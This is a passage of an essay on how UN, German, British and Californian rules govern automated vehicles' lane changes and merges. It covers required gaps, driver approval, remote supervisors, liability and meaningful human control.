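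Germany raised the opposite objection. In a proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, it argued that the formula ignores how vehicles change speed and so requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. The proposal would have let manufacturers use their own formula if they followed the same safety principle, but a later version replaced it. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in 2021 an industry representative withdrew a proposed change to the tolerance on the critical distance.

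The objection is correct, but the effect may be small. For a car merging at 20 metres a second into traffic moving at 30, the formula gives a required gap of 40.7 metres. If the merging car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared throughout, and the gap must never be shorter than the distance that car would travel in one second at its current speed, the required gap is about 37 metres. Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, already requires the system to take its own acceleration or braking into account.

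### Who starts the lane change

Under Regulation 79, the driver must start each lane change with the indicator and be holding the wheel when the car begins to cross. The car may not touch the line until at least three seconds after the driver signals, and the system must cancel the lane change if it hasn't begun within five seconds. In three to five seconds, a car closing at 8 metres a second gains 24 to 40 metres. To leave a gap of 36 metres when the car reaches the line, the driver must therefore signal when the gap is between 60 and 76 metres, depending on the delay.

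The driver therefore approves the lane change, but the software makes the final check on the gap. This division of work is sensible on an open motorway, where the car can stay in its lane if the check fails. It is less suitable for a ramp. The regulation also rules out single-lane ramps, because it limits the function to divided roads with at least two lanes in the same direction.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, applies to newer driver assistance that steers and controls speed together. It allows a manoeuvre to start in three ways. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command unprompted. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes the move and may not begin until the driver agrees, which puts the driver in the loop. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible, and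 then acts by itself, so the driver is only on the loop. People in van Niekerk's experiment took about two seconds to refuse a gap, so a driver who was already watching could just about object in time.

The original text of UN Regulation 171 left blank most of the rules for manoeuvres that the system initiates. Amendments recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) filled them in and allowed systems to skip some requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. Regulation 79 remains in force alongside Regulation 171, and GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments that took effect in September 2025 and made the two consistent.

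Regulation 157 goes furthest in allowing cars to change lanes without human approval. It covers Level 3 systems, which do not require the driver to watch the road, at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Since January 2023, the United Nations text has let these cars change lanes without the driver's approval if there is a reason to, such as a slower vehicle ahead. The table compares the gaps required when the car is travelling at 22 metres a second and the approaching vehicle at 30.

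| Rule | The driver's part | Braking expected from the vehicle behind | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | Starts the lane change | Up to 3 m/s² | 36 m |
| Regulation 171 | Starts it, confirms it or gets notice of it | Up to 3 m/s² | 36 or 44 m |
| Regulation 157, ordinary lane change | None | Up to 3 m/s² | 36 or 44 m |
| Regulation 157, when the car is trying to stop safely | None | Up to 3.7 m/s² | 20 to 42 m |

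The last row covers a car that can't continue and needs to reach a safe place such as the hard shoulder. The car may cut in more closely if it has signalled for at least three seconds and is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane. Accepting a smaller gap makes sense here because staying in a fast lane would also be dangerous. A driver on a ramp that is about to end faces a similar choice, but the looser test doesn't cover an ordinary merge, however little road is left.

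When the driver has less to do, the car must be able to detect vehicles farther behind it, though the required gap doesn't increase. The extra range compensates for the loss of the driver's glance in the mirror. If the sensors find no vehicle in the next lane, the system must allow for one approaching just beyond their range. Regulation 171 sets that vehicle's assumed speed at the speed limit for a driver-initiated lane change and 10 per cent above it for a driver-confirmed one. Regulation 157 sets it at the limit plus 30 km/h. On a motorway with a limit of 110 km/h, a car moving at 22 metres a second would need a rear sensor range of at least 38 metres for a driver-initiated change, 49 metres for a driver-confirmed one and 76 metres under Regulation 157.

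GlobalAutoRegs also lists an adopted amendment to Regulation 157 that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

### Responsibility without the decision

Under Regulation 171 the driver remains responsible in all three arrangements, even when the car decides to change lanes. According to its introduction, a system may not comply with every country's traffic rules, but the driver's involvement is "deemed to compensate for this".

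That is a large assumption. The same introduction warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better, and that monitoring equipment can't directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered, so the system must respond to physical signs instead. It must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, and it may not begin a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. These protections are useful, but a car at freeway speed travels 150 metres in the five seconds before a warning is required.

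The next set of amendments would extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote in June. Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring of drivers but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to self-driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that wrote the draft replied that each version added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety defects in the previous one.

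Norway's concern is well founded. If a car chooses a gap and starts to enter it, giving the driver three seconds to object, the driver does very little of the driving but carries all of the responsibility. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Requiring the driver to confirm the manoeuvre would at least ensure that they knew about it, but they would still be approving a gap that is about to change.

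The UN's vehicle forum is also developing a global regulation for self-driving systems, and in March 2026 it welcomed progress on the draft. Unlike Regulation 157, the draft would have a manufacturer present a documented argument that its system is safe, backed by audits, tests and monitoring on the road. This suits planners that account for other drivers' reactions, which a formula can't easily describe. But checking a safety argument requires access to the company's evidence and the expertise to judge it, whereas an outsider can check a gap of 36 metres from a recording.

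### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor may work remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

The release procedure applies when the vehicle can't go on without breaking a traffic rule, for example when a broken-down truck blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. The vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must release the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it wouldn't endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check it and reject it if it would endanger people.

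German law thus involves a person when a vehicle has stopped or is about to stop. It doesn't require anyone to approve an ordinary merge, because the vehicle must be able to drive itself. This fits the evidence on response times well, because a solid line and a parked truck don't change while the supervisor looks at the video.

The procedure works less well if the vehicle has stopped on a motorway. The supervisor can approve the decision to move off, but the gap will have changed by the time the vehicle does so. For a stopped vehicle with traffic approaching at 30 metres a second, the UN formula gives a minimum gap of 162 metres. Even with that gap, the approaching car could end up almost touching the other vehicle's bumper after braking, because the formula bases the space that must remain on the speed of the vehicle pulling out, which is zero. The software would have to find a longer gap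 and enter it without further approval.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for harm caused by its operation even without fault. Someone injured in a bad merge can therefore claim compensation without first proving that the supervisor made a mistake or finding out whether the software or a person chose the gap. For automated driving, the limits are 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in one incident and 2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary amounts. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

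### Britain's licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the one in Waymo's crash statistics, which compare its cars with the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would fall to 64 per cent when measured against them. The figure of half is a guess, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

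The standard concerns general safety and doesn't set a gap. A careful driver might refuse a space that the UN formula allows. The Highway Code recommends staying at least two seconds behind the car in front on a fast road, but under the formula a car can change lanes and leave the driver behind it a gap of about one second.

The Act also counts a car as driving itself only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. If a remote supervisor watched every merge, ready to brake, the car would therefore not count as driving itself while they were watching. This gives a company a reason not to supervise its cars closely, but also prevents it from calling a supervised car self-driving.

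Two kinds of company take on most of the driver's duties. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. These companies commit a crime if they give the regulator false or misleading safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result.

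Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person inside who may have to take over. That person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the system signals them to take over, the immunity lasts through a transition period that must be long enough for them to prepare. A handover near the end of a short ramp would be unlikely to give them enough time, so this requirement is a good defence against blaming the driver.

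Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. In December 2026, most of the licensing rules in the 2024 system were still only planned. The British government planned to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

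### California and the federal government

California doesn't require a person to approve manoeuvres either. Its rules for driverless testing have long required a communication link between the car and trained remote staff. The DMV's 2025 proposal, which led to the rules it adopted in April 2026, distinguished remote drivers from remote assistants, as the companies do.

The state's newest rules deal mainly with emergencies. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, driverless cars must have a voice link that lets emergency officials on the scene speak to remote staff. Officials can also send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes. That is fast enough to keep most of a fleet out of a fire scene. But a car already on a ramp at 20 metres a second travels more than two kilometres in that time, so the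 law can influence which ramps cars use but not which gaps they enter.

The same law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. California's older definition of an operator is less helpful. If nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is whoever causes the automated driving to engage. In a robotaxi, that might be a passenger who pressed a button, but it would be unreasonable to hold the passenger responsible for a merge. The state also requires companies to show that they can pay at least 5 million dollars in damages. An injured person in California would normally rely on negligence or product liability law, and might have to prove a defect in software that only the company can inspect.

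The DMV can control fleets more directly by restricting a permit, and the freeway order shows that this can work within days. A restriction applies to an entire fleet, and the DMV needs evidence only of a pattern, not of who caused each event.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary federal programme called AV STEP. It would have set different requirements for vehicles that need a person ready to take over and vehicles that don't. Companies would have given the regulator independent assessments of their safety work. This would be a reasonable way to learn how companies use remote staff, but those with the weakest practices could decline to join. A binding rule could set standards for training, workload and delay. Markey's office found that each company now chooses its own.

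### Meaningful human control

These laws leave most decisions about gaps to software. Critics argue that a machine can't be blamed or punished and can't understand what it owes the people it puts at risk, so a human should remain in control of decisions that could kill. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand more than a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them.

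In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly and applied it to self-driving cars as well as weapons. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person accepts as their own. On their account, a human can control a machine without operating it if the machine meets two conditions.

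The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the designers think that avoiding a short delay never justifies forcing another driver to brake hard, the car should recognise and refuse any gap that would force a driver to do so. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

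A driver's hand on the wheel doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, and a car with nobody inside could meet both. In Tempe, Vasquez had full control of the brakes, but the car didn't respond to her reasons for wanting to avoid a pedestrian because she wasn't watching.

### Approval or company liability

Approving each merge seems to satisfy tracking, because the car would act on a person's judgement of the actual scene, but under the UN formula that judgement can become out of date in less than a second. The car in the first section travels at 20 metres a second, with a rear gap of 50 metres and traffic approaching at 30 metres a second. The gap is acceptable at first because it exceeds the critical distance of 40.7 metres. But it shrinks by 10 metres a second while the car holds its speed, so it becomes too short after 0.9 seconds. People in van Niekerk's experiment took longer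 than that to accept a gap.

If the designer has the software repeat the check after the person approves, the software makes the decision that matters and the person can only veto a merge. A threshold set by an engineer also tracks the designers' reasons more consistently than a person's moment-to-moment judgement, and others can examine it beforehand.

Human approval is better at keeping a car's decisions in line with the relevant reasons when the software has missed a lasting fact, such as a lane closure. The German release procedure uses human judgement for this sort of decision, but it depends on the vehicle detecting that it has a problem.

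Company liability affects what a car tracks only by giving the company a reason to build that tracking in, and the reason may be weak. If faster merging brings in more money than the resulting injuries cost, a company could pay the claims and keep the short gaps. Insurance spreads the cost further. A court may also take years to decide a case while the fleet keeps using the same threshold. The rules therefore also need to set a minimum gap and let a regulator suspend permits.

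A stronger argument for human approval is that it makes responsibility easier to trace. If a named person pressed "go", an investigator knows whom to ask, while responsibility inside a large company can get lost among hundreds of engineers. But a remote assistant who doesn't know how often the software is wrong, or how it will use their answer, couldn't fairly be held responsible for the whole merge.

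The people who choose the critical gap are better placed to understand its effects. But holding only the company liable doesn't fully satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition either, because they require a human being who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. A law could meet this requirement by making the company name a person who approves the merging software, with access to the evidence and the authority to stop a release. The British offences for false safety information are a step in this direction, but they punish dishonesty, so an honest manager who approved a badly chosen gap would not commit them.

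Learned planners are the hardest case for this solution, because engineers can't easily inspect a trained network. The person who signed would have to rely on tests of the network's behavior, and would know its limits only as far as the tests revealed them. Approving each merge wouldn't help, because the supervisor would know even less about the network. A company could instead put a simple check, such as the UN formula, between the network and the steering. The person who signed would then at least know which gaps the check would reject, whatever the network proposed.
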